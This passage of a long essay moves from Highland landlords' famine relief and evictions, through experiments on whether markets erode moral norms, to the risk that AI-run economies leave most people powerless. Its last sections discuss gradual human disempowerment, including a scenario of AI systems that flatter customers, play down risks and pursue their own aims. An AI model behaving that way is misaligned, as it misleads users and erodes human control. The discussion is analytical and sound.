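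The same calculation could lead a landlord either to give his tenants relief or to remove them. From 1849 landlords heard rumours that the government would extend the poor law to the able-bodied and charge the cost to their estates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that relief for a family costs 15 a season and that a pound next season is worth 0.9 of a pound today, as in the earlier model. If the landlord expects to pay every season, the family will cost him 15 / (1 − 0.9) = 150 at today's value, and a passage to Canada at 40 is much cheaper. If he expects to pay only after a bad harvest, one year in five, the average cost is 3 a season, or 30 in total at today's value, which is less than the fare.

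On Lewis, the smaller estimate would have been more accurate after 1854. Matheson or his estate advanced food and seed in only six of the next thirty years, worth £4,213 in all, but so many people had left by then that the comparison makes those who stayed look more self-sufficient than they were. In 1851 nobody could know that the blight would ease, and landlords feared they would have to support their tenants permanently. Compulsion therefore made unwilling owners feed people in 1847, but it also gave them a reason to get rid of those people, because the duty might last.

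Landlords varied in how much they helped or pressed people to emigrate. The second Duke of Sutherland effectively forbade his agent to use eviction to make people emigrate, and gave money to those whose savings would not cover a farm in Canada. Matheson provided clothes, the passage, a week's food on arrival and the journey inland, but his staff also reminded tenants of their arrears. A witness in the 1880s said that there had been "a great deal of forcing", though the police had not taken anyone.

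Gordon's tenants fared worst. In 1850, 1,965 of Barra's 2,300 people were on relief. That winter a group of destitute islanders appeared on the streets of Glasgow, and supporters said they were among 132 families he had evicted in May. Gordon denied evicting anyone in bad weather. Another group told a Gaelic-speaking journalist in Inverness that Gordon's men had pulled down their houses two or three years before, without legal notice, so that he could let the land to large farmers. In 1851 he offered free passage to Quebec, and about 1,700 people from Barra and South Uist took it. Some said that his agent and a constable had forced others aboard. Many children arrived almost naked, and the Canadian authorities spent £670 sending the emigrants on to places where they could find work.

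### Faith, reputation, state pressure and debt

Religious duty was clearest among people who owned no land in the Highlands. The Free Church raised the alarm about the famine in 1846, fed people of every denomination and arranged for more than 3,000 men to work on Lowland railways. Faith did less to restrain landlords, and some people used it to excuse severity. The Central Board called the famine the work of the "Divine hand", and one of its inspectors argued against generous relief because he thought Highlanders should feel the judgement. In 1771 Colin MacDonald of Boisdale, a recent convert to Presbyterianism, refused to renew the leases of 36 of his roughly 300 Catholic families.

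Concern for reputation had a larger effect, especially on owners rich enough to worry about it. Newspaper reports changed how the Sutherlands cleared their land, and the next duke was careful during the famine. Even Gordon answered his critics with a list of what he had spent. But a landlord could satisfy public opinion by providing either land or decent ships, so concern for reputation did more to improve the conditions in which people left than to help them stay.

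State pressure had the clearest result, since Gordon did not feed his tenants until officials threatened him. The effect lasted only as long as the officials' attention. From late 1847 the government left relief to the Central Board, and Arnaud notes that Gordon pressed Barra's own poor-law board to refuse assistance. When the Central Board's money ran out in 1850, the government declined to provide more.

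Debt worked against the landlords most attached to their people. MacLeod's willingness to buy food helped to ruin him. When a family like his sold up, the buyer usually came from outside the Highlands and could pay emigrants' fares. When an estate went to trustees, the law required them to protect the creditors, whatever the old owner had promised. More than two-thirds of Highland estates had changed hands by the end of the 1850s.

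### How far kinship mattered

Kinship mattered to some owners. The Mackenzies of Gairloch are said to have refused to evict a single tenant, although their estate ran at a loss, and people evicted elsewhere came to live there. Richards (2007) recounts in *Debating the Highland Clearances* that when a third of the people of St Kilda left for Australia in 1853, their landlord went with them as far as Glasgow, begged them to stay and wept when they sailed. He could hardly have expected much profit from such a remote island.

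Other hereditary owners behaved no better than strangers. Alexander MacDonell of Glengarry presented himself as the last true Highland chief while steadily evicting his tenants. McNeill squeezed his own islanders to pay for a failed business. Matheson, a newcomer to Lewis, spent more on relief than most chiefs could have raised. On this evidence, wealth predicts a landlord's help in the famine better than descent does. The comparison is imperfect because debt had already forced out many of the old families by 1846, and those who remained were often the poorest.

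Kinship may have slowed the first evictions after 1746, but rising demand for sheep and cattle explains the timing well enough without it. Landlords resettled people on crofts, but this is weak evidence of loyalty because they were then short of workers for kelp and fishing. Kinship seems to have changed how particular families behaved, at great cost to themselves, without changing the general outcome.

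Historians disagree about how much choice landlords had. Malcolm Gray, writing in 1957, thought the landlords were not at fault and blamed the pressure that an industrial economy put on a weaker society. Angus, in a student article, objects that Gray had few sources for what Highlanders thought. Devine says that landlords saw no workable alternative to sheep, but stresses how few legal limits they faced. Richards calls the great evictions plain exercises of landlord power against the wishes of the people, but also points out that the population of the Highlands kept rising until 1851 and that many displaced people settled elsewhere in the region. Gray is persuasive about the poverty of the Highlands and the decline of the kelp industry, but he says less about why landlords facing the same prices treated their tenants so differently.

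Historians disagree about whether tenants resisted. Hunter and Devine describe people too demoralised by famine to protest. Richards found about forty cases in which communities opposed eviction, usually by turning back the officer who brought the notice, and troops intervened at least ten times. Other historians regard these protests as brief and doomed. Arnaud argues that historians have overlooked quieter resistance, including petitions to the Central Board and refusals to work on its terms. At Kilmuir on Skye, only ten men joined the road works in April 1848. None of this resistance stopped emigration, though the Kildonan riot had won better prices for cattle.

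The belief in a right to land outlasted most of the chiefs. After bad harvests in 1882, crofters formed a Land League on the Irish model, and five Highland seats elected candidates it had endorsed in the 1885 election. The Crofters' Holdings Act of 1886 gave crofters secure possession of their land. By then they had votes, an organisation and much public sympathy, and they did not need the landlord to regard them as kin. The Act gave no such security to the cottars, the poorest people in the crofting townships, who had no formal tenancy to protect.

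## Whether buying and selling wears away moral norms

Highland landlords dropped their duties to their people as they were learning to let land to the highest bidder and ceasing to need most of those who lived on it. The collapse of the kelp trade gave landlords a reason to abandon their tenants even if their morals stayed the same, though Polanyi and Carlyle would have blamed the habits of the market.

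If markets themselves wear away moral norms, people should behave worse when money or bargaining enters a situation and nothing else changes. Societies that trade a great deal should also care less about fairness than those that trade little. Economists and anthropologists have tested both predictions.

### A fine for late parents

In *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over twenty weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four, and when parents came late a teacher had to wait with the children for no extra pay. After four weeks of counting late arrivals, the researchers had six randomly chosen centres announce a fine of ten shekels per child for parents more than ten minutes late. The fine was less than three dollars, about what a babysitter earned in half an hour. The six centres dropped it at the start of the seventeenth week.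 The table gives the average counts for each group.

| Late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine in six centres) | Weeks 17–20 (no fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled, and it did not fall when the fine ended. One explanation is that parents had thought of the waiting teacher as a generous person whose patience they should not abuse. Once lateness had a price, they felt free to buy as much of it as they liked.

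In Gneezy and Rustichini's other explanation, the fine changed what parents expected the centre to do, not their morals. The contract did not mention lateness, so a parent who came late too often might have feared that the centre would expel the child. A manager who responded with a ten-shekel fine showed that she was unlikely to do anything worse. Parents still knew this after the fine ended, which would explain why they kept coming late. A change in morals explains this less easily, and Gneezy and Rustichini had to suppose a further norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity". They concluded that they could not tell from their data which explanation was right.

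Gneezy and Rustichini repeated their day-care study in ten centres over eighteen weeks. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), an unpublished note, they report the same rise in lateness, which went up again after the fine ended. This time they had figures for each family, and the families who had been late most often at the start increased their lateness most. The fine seems to have freed people already inclined to come late more than it corrupted the punctual ones.

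The town of Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, got the opposite result when it began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had consulted parents first, and it justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused the staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. There was no comparison group, so something else may have contributed to the fall. Parents in Asnières were also more punctual to begin with, as fewer than one pick-up in a hundred was late before the fine, against nearly five in a hundred in the Haifa centres.

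The threat of exclusion could explain the French result without any appeal to morals, just as its absence could explain the Israeli one. But the comparison shows that charging for bad behaviour need not turn it into a service for sale. An Oxford baker who paid £5 for selling light loaves in 1795 had not bought permission to go on selling them. Individuals also respond differently to penalties. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Fee vs Fine*, people could take money, and once there was a penalty for doing so, some took more and others stopped. A fee paid beforehand reduced the total taken, but a fine of the same size afterwards made no significant difference.

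Paying may still make people feel they have settled a moral debt. Carlyle's mill-owner thought he owed his starving workers nothing because he had paid their wages in full. Deschamps and Pénin quote a similar line from Dostoevsky's novel *Humiliated and Insulted*, that whoever pays for a service has done his whole duty to his neighbour. A Highland landlord who had bought his tenants' passage to Canada may have felt the same, though we cannot know that from the day-care studies.

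### The price of a mouse

The economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested the effect of bargaining more directly in *Morals and Markets*, published in *Science* in 2013. They offered people in Bonn ten euros to let a laboratory mouse be gassed. The mice were surplus animals that laboratories would otherwise have killed, and the experimenters bought and cared for those that people saved. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 124 people made this choice alone. Another 72 bargained in pairs of one buyer and one seller over how to divide twenty euros, and the mouse died if they agreed. In a larger market, seven buyers bargained with nine sellers.

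In an experiment by Falk and Szech, people could let a mouse die in exchange for money. About 46 per cent of those who decided alone would do so for ten euros. In the markets, 72 per cent of sellers who traded in pairs and 76 per cent of those in a larger group would do it for ten euros or less. The price in the larger market fell to about five euros, according to Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013). Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

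Their comparison was flawed because people who decided alone chose once, while those in the markets traded for ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, varied the market and the number of rounds separately. They matched 604 students in Zurich into pairs, and each pair could either share twenty Swiss francs or have the experimenters give sixty to a charity for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. In the market version, pairs had three minutes to agree on how to divide the twenty francs. In the other, one student decided which divisions to accept and the partner had no say.

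The table gives the share of deciders and bargainers who would cancel the operation for ten francs or less. For the ten-round versions, it gives this share first using the lowest sum each person would take in any round, as Falk and Szech did, and then using each person's median sum.

| | One round | Ten rounds, lowest sum | Ten rounds, median sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41.2% | 69.4% | 57.1% |
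| Two people bargain | 41.8% | 74.5% | 56.6% |

Bargaining made almost no difference. Repeating the choice over ten rounds did, but partly because of how the researchers measured willingness. Anyone willing to take the money in one round counted as willing, however generous they had been in the other nine. Of the 98 students who decided alone, 57 changed their minds at least once. In their most selfish round, 51 of those 57 would take ten francs or less, but only 24 would in their most generous round, about the same share as among students who chose once. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may have treated one good choice as permission for a bad one. Measured by the median, the share still rises, but by less, from about 42 to 57 per cent.

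In the earlier model of a patron and his client, repetition kept the patron honest because the client could withdraw his labour the next season. The leprosy patient could not respond at all, so ten rounds only gave the students more chances to take the money.

Bartling and colleagues tested one simple kind of market, in which either trader could save the patient by refusing to trade, and they did not claim that markets never weaken morals.

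### When somebody else would do it

Traders in a large market can seldom prevent a trade by refusing to take part. In *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), a release from the University of Bonn, Falk described the excuse this gives them: "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will."

Suppose that a trader gains *g* from a deal that harms someone, and that preventing the harm would be worth *m* to her. If she refuses, there is a probability *q* that another trader makes the deal anyway, so refusing prevents the harm only with probability 1 − *q*. If she cares only about results, she will trade when

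*g* > (1 − *q*)*m*.

With *g* at 50 cents and *m* at two euros, she refuses if nobody would replace her. If the chance of replacement is nine in ten, refusing is worth only 20 cents to her, so she trades, even though she cares about the victim as much as before. Someone who thinks the deal is wrong in itself would refuse in both cases.

Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2020), in *Morals in multi-unit markets*, set up markets of five buyers and five sellers in which each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. In one market each person could trade only one unit, so refusing usually prevented a trade. In another, any trader could supply or buy everything, so one person's refusal prevented no trades. People who decided alone repeated their choices as often as the traders did, which corrected the flaw in the mouse experiment.

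Morals weakened somewhat in the single-unit market. In the market where traders could replace one another, people traded as though the vaccines did not matter. There, 83 per cent tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and lost a vaccine donation, compared with 16 per cent in the single-unit market. The same thing happened in groups made up only of people with middling scruples, so the least scrupulous people did not cause it by taking over the trade.

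The researchers also asked how socially appropriate trading was, and people judged it about equally inappropriate in every market. Where they were replaceable, though, they traded anyway. The rich farmers of Sedaka had likewise held on to their beliefs about charity more than they kept up the practice. Ziegler and colleagues cite an experiment, however, in which people did not use replaceability as an excuse when a clear norm condemned the selfish choice.

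The result fits the eighteenth-century grain trade well. A farmer near Exeter who refused to sell to a London dealer in 1795 could expect his neighbour to fill the order, leaving the town no better fed. The Highland evictions are a poor fit because only the landlord could evict his tenants, and if he refused, they stayed. A landlord in debt had a better excuse, since he could say that his creditors' trustees would clear the land if he did not.

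### Forty-five experiments at once

A single design can mislead, as the mouse experiment did, so for *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked many research teams to design their own tests of whether competition makes people behave worse. They picked 45 of the 95 designs they received and randomly assigned 18,123 people to them. On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

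The results of the 45 designs also varied much more than chance would produce, so the damage that competition does depends heavily on details such as who suffers from a selfish choice and whether refusing would help them. Competition is also not quite the same as a market, since people compete for prizes and promotions without selling anything. Still, if trade and rivalry reliably destroyed scruples, the average effect should have been much larger.

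### Fairness among strangers

Most of these experiments put people who had grown up with markets into another market for an hour. Living with trade for generations could have quite different effects, and the best evidence on that comes from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues, who in 2001 published the results of bargaining games in fifteen small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers. One player proposed how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refused, neither got anything. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, who traded little outside the family, offered about a quarter on average, while the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia offered more than half.

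A second study, published in 2010, measured a household's exposure to markets by the share of its food that it bought. In one game, the first player chose how much of a sum of money to give to a second player, who could not refuse. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania who bought almost none of their food, gave about a quarter, while people in rural Missouri, who bought all of theirs, gave nearly half. Across the whole sample, people in societies that bought more of their food made fairer offers.

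This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect from Polanyi's argument. People who buy their food from strangers every day need rules for dealing decently with them, and may carry those rules into a game. But the evidence is a correlation, as Bartling and colleagues point out, and communities that were already fair to strangers may have found it easier to trade. People who belonged to a world religion such as Islam or Christianity also tended to make fairer offers. The whale hunters' generosity did not come from trade alone, since they had to hunt in crews and share the catch.

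### The customary price today

Thompson's crowds thought that a seller should not raise his price just because people were desperate. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler found much the same belief in Toronto and Vancouver. For *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), they telephoned residents and asked them to judge short stories about shops, landlords and employers. In the best-known story, a hardware shop raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. Of the 107 people who heard it, 82 per cent called this unfair.

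Most people accepted a price rise that covered a seller's higher costs. When a shortage made a grocer pay 30 cents more for each lettuce, 79 per cent thought he could pass the increase on to customers. But when a grocer raised the price of peanut butter already on his shelves because the wholesale price had gone up, 79 per cent called it unfair. Kahneman and his co-authors concluded that people think customers are entitled to the usual price and sellers to their usual profit. The Assize of Bread had followed nearly the same rule, since the price of a loaf rose with the price of wheat and the baker kept his allowance.

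In 1990 Robert Shiller, Maxim Boycko and Vladimir Korobov asked people in Moscow and New York whether it was fair for flower sellers to raise their prices on a holiday, when demand was high. About two-thirds in each city said no, so the belief that such increases are unfair does not depend on living in a rich market economy. If decades of buying and selling had worn this norm away, New Yorkers should have minded much less than Muscovites, who had lived with official prices all their lives.

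More than thirty American states have turned the norm into law by banning price gouging, meaning steep price rises in an emergency. New York passed the first such statute in 1979, after a jump in the price of heating oil. California generally forbids sellers to charge more than 10 per cent above the earlier price once officials have declared an emergency, unless their own costs have risen. Most economists would side with Smith against such laws. Few of the leading economists polled by the University of Chicago in 2012 supported a similar bill in Connecticut.

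The public can enforce the norm without a court. In March 2020 Matt Colvin of Tennessee had about 17,700 bottles of hand sanitiser, which he and his brother had bought up from shops in Tennessee and Kentucky to resell online. An Elizabethan magistrate would have called this engrossing. Amazon stopped him from selling the sanitiser. After the *New York Times* reported the story, strangers sent him abuse, and he gave the bottles away.

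Poor people in countries with recent food-price rises hold similar views. Naomi Hossain and Devangana Kalita's *Moral economy in a global era* (2014) draws on interviews with low-income people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Kenya and Zambia around the time of the 2011 price spike. They complained of traders who hoarded and colluded, and expected the government to act. Most of them bought their food in markets, as the English weavers had, but they did not accept that sellers could charge whatever a shortage allowed.

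### People with nothing to trade

Markets seem to make people less reluctant to harm outsiders when every trader is replaceable, and charging for help that was once free can make people less hesitant to take advantage of it. Trade does not seem to have weakened the belief in a fair price, and it may have strengthened fair dealing between strangers. But the norms that do well under markets are mostly about how to treat customers and workers, and they offer little to people who are neither.

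A fair price may still leave a customer without enough to live on. Under the rule that Canadians applied to lettuce, a grocer may pass on the full increase in his costs. The Oxford bakers did this in the dearth of 1800–01, and many labourers could not have bought the bread without help from the parish.

Kahneman and his co-authors also asked about wages. In one story, a photocopying shop pays its one employee $9 an hour. Other shops nearby begin hiring people for similar work at $7, so the owner cuts his employee's pay to $7. Of the people asked, 83 per cent called this unfair. In another version, the employee leaves and the owner hires a replacement at $7, which 73 per cent found acceptable. The first employee had a claim to $9 because the owner had been paying it. The replacement had a claim only to the going rate, and someone the owner never hires has no claim on him.

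The claim can also end when the job does. In another of their stories, a house painter who pays two assistants $9 an hour switches to landscaping, where wages are lower, and cuts their pay to $7. This time 63 per cent thought the cut acceptable. Cotton planters and the rice farmers of Sedaka changed the work far more when they bought or hired machines, and few people who reason in this way would say that an employer must keep paying for work that no longer exists.

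Fairness between traders also weakens when too many people compete on one side. In the game Henrich's team used, the person who receives the offer can refuse it and leave both players with nothing, so the person making the offer has a selfish reason to be generous. Ziegler and colleagues mention versions in which several people compete on one side of the bargain, and that side ends up with almost nothing. After 1815, labourers in a southern English parish with more men than jobs were in much the same position.

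The dictator game, in which the other player cannot refuse the offer, is a better test of duties to people with nothing to trade. People from market societies gave generously in it, and those in Missouri gave nearly half to someone who could do nothing for them. But the researchers had just handed them the money, and the other player came from their own community. In *Hardnose the Dictator* (2002), Todd Cherry and his co-authors had people earn the money first by answering test questions, and most then gave nothing.

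## What the history implies for economies run by AI

The players in Cherry's experiment who kept all their money were dealing with a recipient who could neither help nor harm them. Some writers on AI think most people could become as powerless as that recipient in relation to whoever owns or controls the machines. Earlier losses of this kind were local. A cotton tenant who lost his place to a machine could look for work in Chicago, and an evicted crofter could farm in Canada, because people elsewhere still wanted labour. If AI systems did nearly all work more cheaply than people, displaced workers would have no such place to go.

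### Why most people could lose their hold on the powerful

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 set of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that states and large companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. These two reasons are close to the terms in the patron's inequality for the client's labour and the damage he can do. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken both reasons. Governments would raise their money from AI companies and would gain nothing by paying for schools or unemployment benefit.

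Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a related argument in the same year and called the process "gradual disempowerment", in contrast to the sudden AI takeover that earlier writers had feared (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026). *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) summarizes their argument as saying that governments respond to their citizens because citizens drive the economy, and would respond much less once AI did.

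The main evidence comes from countries that depend on oil or minerals, whose rulers need little from their people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat in power since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed in abject poverty. *Token Taxes* lists Oman among the countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

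Eibl and Hertog think rulers share their income when they fear revolt. If so, rulers whose income does not depend on workers may or may not share it, depending on what the people can threaten. Bohstedt reached much the same conclusion about English magistrates.

### What a worker would still earn

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, worked out what would happen to wages if computers could do all economically valuable work, given enough computing capacity. Restrepo is an economist at Yale who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, an AI company. He distinguishes work that is essential to growth, such as producing food and energy, from work that is not, such as crafts and hospitality. In his model, firms eventually use computers for all the essential work and may leave some of the rest to people.

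Suppose that replacing a worker takes *C* units of computing, and that one more unit adds *A* to output. The worker saves the firm *A* × *C*, so nobody will pay her more than that. She still earns something, because computing is scarce and has other uses. But *C* stays the same while the total stock of computing, *Q*, keeps growing. If replacing every worker would take *H* units, labour's share of income cannot exceed

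*H* / (*Q* + *H*).

If *H* is 100, the limit is a half when *Q* is 100, a tenth when *Q* is 900, and a hundredth when *Q* is 9,900.

Restrepo roughly estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers today perform 10²¹. Eight billion brains would therefore have at least 8,000 times the computing power of those computers, and possibly 8 million times. Computing would have to grow by that factor, or double 13 to 23 times, before the limit on labour's share fell to a half. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), the computing devoted to leading AI models doubles every six months. At that pace, the growth would take between six and a half and eleven and a half years. But the world's total computing power grows more slowly than the part devoted to AI, and the comparison with brains is little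 better than a guess.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they do now. A few of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. If the market employs them elsewhere, they must be worth at least as much there. The argument applies only to total wages, so people with particular skills could still earn less.

It also assumes that the zone can get land and energy, and the history of the Highlands suggests it might not. Tenants in Strathnaver could have gone on growing what they had always grown, but sheep farmers offered more for the land. Restrepo accepts that his argument breaks down when other resources are scarce. He replies that AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. He also argues that wages and rents together would still rise because "we own these other factors just as we own labor", but the tenants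 in Strathnaver did not own their land.

A worker who keeps her wage may still lose all the other support her employer gives her. Cotton planters paid their tenants' doctors' bills because a loyal tenant was worth more to them than a stranger hired for the day. An employer who can get the same work from AI at the same price has no reason to pay for loyalty.

### How far employers still depend on people

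In late 2026 employers still need most of their workers. *No Widespread Displacement*, an August 2026 study by the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, nonetheless found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. An employer can choose not to hire a beginner without evicting or dismissing anyone. The loss therefore falls on someone with no past service to appeal to, like the replacement in the photocopying shop, who had a claim only to the going rate.

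AI's effect on wages can be abrupt. In Restrepo's model, wages move smoothly if a shortage of computing limits automation. If a lack of know-how limits it, a group's wages can drop suddenly when computers become able to do the last task its members could do. Planters who had bought mechanical pickers still needed tenants to hoe until weedkillers arrived. An employer's need for workers today is therefore weak evidence that he will need them in five years.

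Manual workers may keep their bargaining power longer than office workers because, as *Redistributive Policies* suggests, manual work may take longer to automate. Restrepo expects large but temporary pay gains for people whose tasks computers cannot yet do, so a country's electricians could be better off than ever while its translators lose their trade.

### Soldiers, taxpayers and customers

Rulers have also needed people to fight. Highland chiefs gave land in return for military service, and the demands of the English poor carried most weight in wartime. Drago and Laine cite an earlier example from MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons gave power to a small elite in chariots. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large armies of ordinary men, and power spread more widely. Autonomous drones could reverse that spread by making recruits unnecessary. They would also remove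 a check on governments, since soldiers sometimes side with the crowd, as some militiamen did in Sussex in 1795.

Citizens also matter as taxpayers. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the revenue of the average state in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether rich countries' accounts start to resemble those of Norway and Saudi Arabia. If wages shrank as a share of income, governments would have to tax the owners of computing power, and would then have reason to keep a few large companies content.

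A company needs people as customers only while their money comes from somewhere other than the company. Suppose the owner of an automated factory gives people £100, which they spend on goods that cost him £70 to make. He gets his £100 back but has given away £70 worth of goods. He may choose to make this gift, but it earns him nothing. Drago and Laine think that much of the economy could eventually run without human consumers, with companies selling energy, land, chips and robots to each other.

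### Votes and disruption

People do not lose the legal right to vote when their labour loses its value. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, responds to the fear that AI will disempower humans by arguing that they will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and can direct money to those who lose their jobs. The history gives this argument some support. Highland crofters won secure tenure in 1886, long after most landlords had stopped wanting their labour, and voting rights for Black southerners helped to win food aid after the mechanical cotton picker had reduced demand for their labour.

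Norway is the best modern case. Its oil fund belongs to the public, and the country was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, and nobody has yet run a democracy in which most voters contribute almost nothing to output.

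Acemoglu and Robinson's account gives a reason to doubt that the vote would protect people in an economy run by AI. A vote was harder to take back than a relief payment partly because the new voters could still riot, strike or refuse to serve. If voters could do none of these things, a government would risk less by postponing an election. The crofters and the southern voters also lived among millions of people whose labour was still needed, and could form alliances with them.

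Drago and Laine also doubt that the threat of revolt would survive. They argue that a ruler who shares money out of fear can go back to repression, that AI would let him detect nearly every plot, and that cheap, effective drones could defeat an armed uprising. AI could also make watchmen very cheap, which was enough to end relief in the earlier model of riot.

For now, people can still obstruct the building of data centres, which need land, power, water and permits and stand in particular places, like the barns and mills that crowds once attacked. In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), the British MP Liam Byrne describes how opposition to data centres spread across the United States in the summer of 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, and Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, both called for a halt to new ones. Byrne compares this with the burning of the Albion Mill, London's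 first steam-powered mill. Many people blamed the fire on local millers afraid for their trade. Modern opponents have mostly worked through planning law and elected officials, so their success depends on votes as well as on the companies' need for sites.

### What generosity would cost

The most hopeful reply is that looking after everybody would come to cost a small share of output. Suppose output is 100 today and people without capital need 60 of it to live as they do now. If AI makes output grow by 10 per cent a year, the same standard of living takes a smaller share each year. The table shows this case and two less favourable ones, all with invented figures.

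| Years from now | Output | Share needed for today's standard of living | Share needed if the standard rises 5% a year | Share needed if a third of the cost rises with output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 259 | 23% | 38% | 35% |
| 20 | 673 | 9% | 24% | 26% |
| 30 | 1,745 | 3% | 15% | 22% |

In the first case, thirty years of growth cut the cost of supporting everyone but the owners from three-fifths of output to about one-thirtieth. If the owners of a tenth of output were willing, they could then cover that cost with about a third of their income. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) reaches a similar result for workers. When output grows, a tax on people whose skills AI makes more valuable can leave those whose skills it replaces better off too.

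The calculation shows what owners could afford to give, but not whether they would give it. Suppose an owner's satisfaction depends on the logarithm of her income, so that losing a given fraction hurts her equally whether she is rich or very rich. Giving up a share *s* then lowers her satisfaction by −ln(1 − *s*), which is 0.92 at 60 per cent and 0.035 at 3.4 per cent. She gives if she values the good it does more than the satisfaction she loses, so the concern she needs to feel for other people falls by a factor of 26 when the share falls from 60 to 3.4 per cent. It never falls to zero, so an owner with no concern for others gives nothing however rich she becomes.

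Colonel Gordon's record suggests that owners who can easily afford to help may still give little. His famine relief came to roughly a six-hundredth of the fortune he later left, while Sir James Matheson spent ten times as much without any threats from officials. Matheson's wealth made his generosity on Lewis possible, but the people of Barra had Gordon as their landlord. A dependent population is safer if many owners can each afford to help, because then only a few of them need to be as generous as Matheson.

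The last column of the table corresponds to the Highland case. It assumes that a third of the cost goes on land and energy, and that their prices rise as fast as output because data centres and factories need them too. The share then never drops below 20 per cent. Owners would also gain by moving people off valuable land, an incentive they would lack if people were merely cheap to feed.

Competition between states matters most at the start. Drago and Laine warn that a state that taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind its rivals. A country that gives up 3 per cent of its output falls behind slowly, but the cost is far higher in the early years, when many more people have just lost their wages. Smith's free trade had a similar weakness, because its benefits took years to arrive.

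### People who own capital

Another reply is that humans would still own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income from capital goes to people. Even if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them at more than 50 per cent. The notes conclude that the more likely danger is that a few humans will hold power.

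If shares grew as fast as output in the table, $50,000 invested today would become about $870,000 in thirty years, but someone with no capital would gain nothing from this growth. *Redistributive Policies* observes that labour is spread fairly evenly, since each person has one brain, while capital is concentrated and ownership of AI even more so. A commenter on the LessWrong post *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* said that 7 per cent of American tax returns include any rental income, and guessed that somewhat more than 1 per cent of Americans could live easily on land rents.

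In an economy owned by a few humans, the older accounts of duty would still apply. Owners could be kind, care about their reputations, believe in God or fear the voters. They could also behave like the farmers of Sedaka, who agreed that the rich should help the poor but denied being rich. But their reputations would depend less on the people they left out, because the opinions they valued would increasingly be those of other owners.

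### If AI systems held the power

The case is different if AI systems make the important decisions and humans cannot reverse them. An AI system does not need human workers, faces no social pressure from neighbours, and may not fear revolt. Any duty it kept towards humans would have to come from how people designed it, or from laws that it or somebody else enforced.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are unlikely to lose control gradually if AI systems are aligned, meaning that they do what people intend. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. Truthful AI advisers would warn them that they were losing control, and they would have strong reason to agree on a halt. Its rough guess is that a gradual loss of control with aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

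The same notes also include an attempt at the strongest case for the opposite view. Imagine about twenty leading AI companies in rival countries. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks, so companies sell those. Some people insist on truthful AI, but they start fewer companies and hold a shrinking share of wealth. Others decide that an AI system pursuing its own aims is using resources well enough. Humans decide less each year, although nobody seizes anything. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises gradual scenarios of this kind for assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose ground. English farm labourers did interrupt it for a time in 1830, when many farmers put their threshing machines away.

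The patron's inequality describes somebody who cares only about his own gain, but an AI system's aims come from its training. If developers could train it to care whether people have enough to live on, it would keep helping people who had no leverage, without tiring of them or needing their gratitude. Some human officials have behaved this way, such as those who fed Bengal in 1873–74 without waiting for a riot, but nobody could ensure that the next governor would do the same.

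The reply depends on developers knowing how to instil such a norm and check that it has taken hold, and on whoever controls the system leaving the norm alone. An owner could retrain a system that gave away too much, or replace it with one that gave less. Competition would also give owners the excuse that Ziegler and colleagues found among replaceable traders, that refusing changes nothing because somebody else will do it. A norm of helping the needy also doesn't specify who counts as needy.

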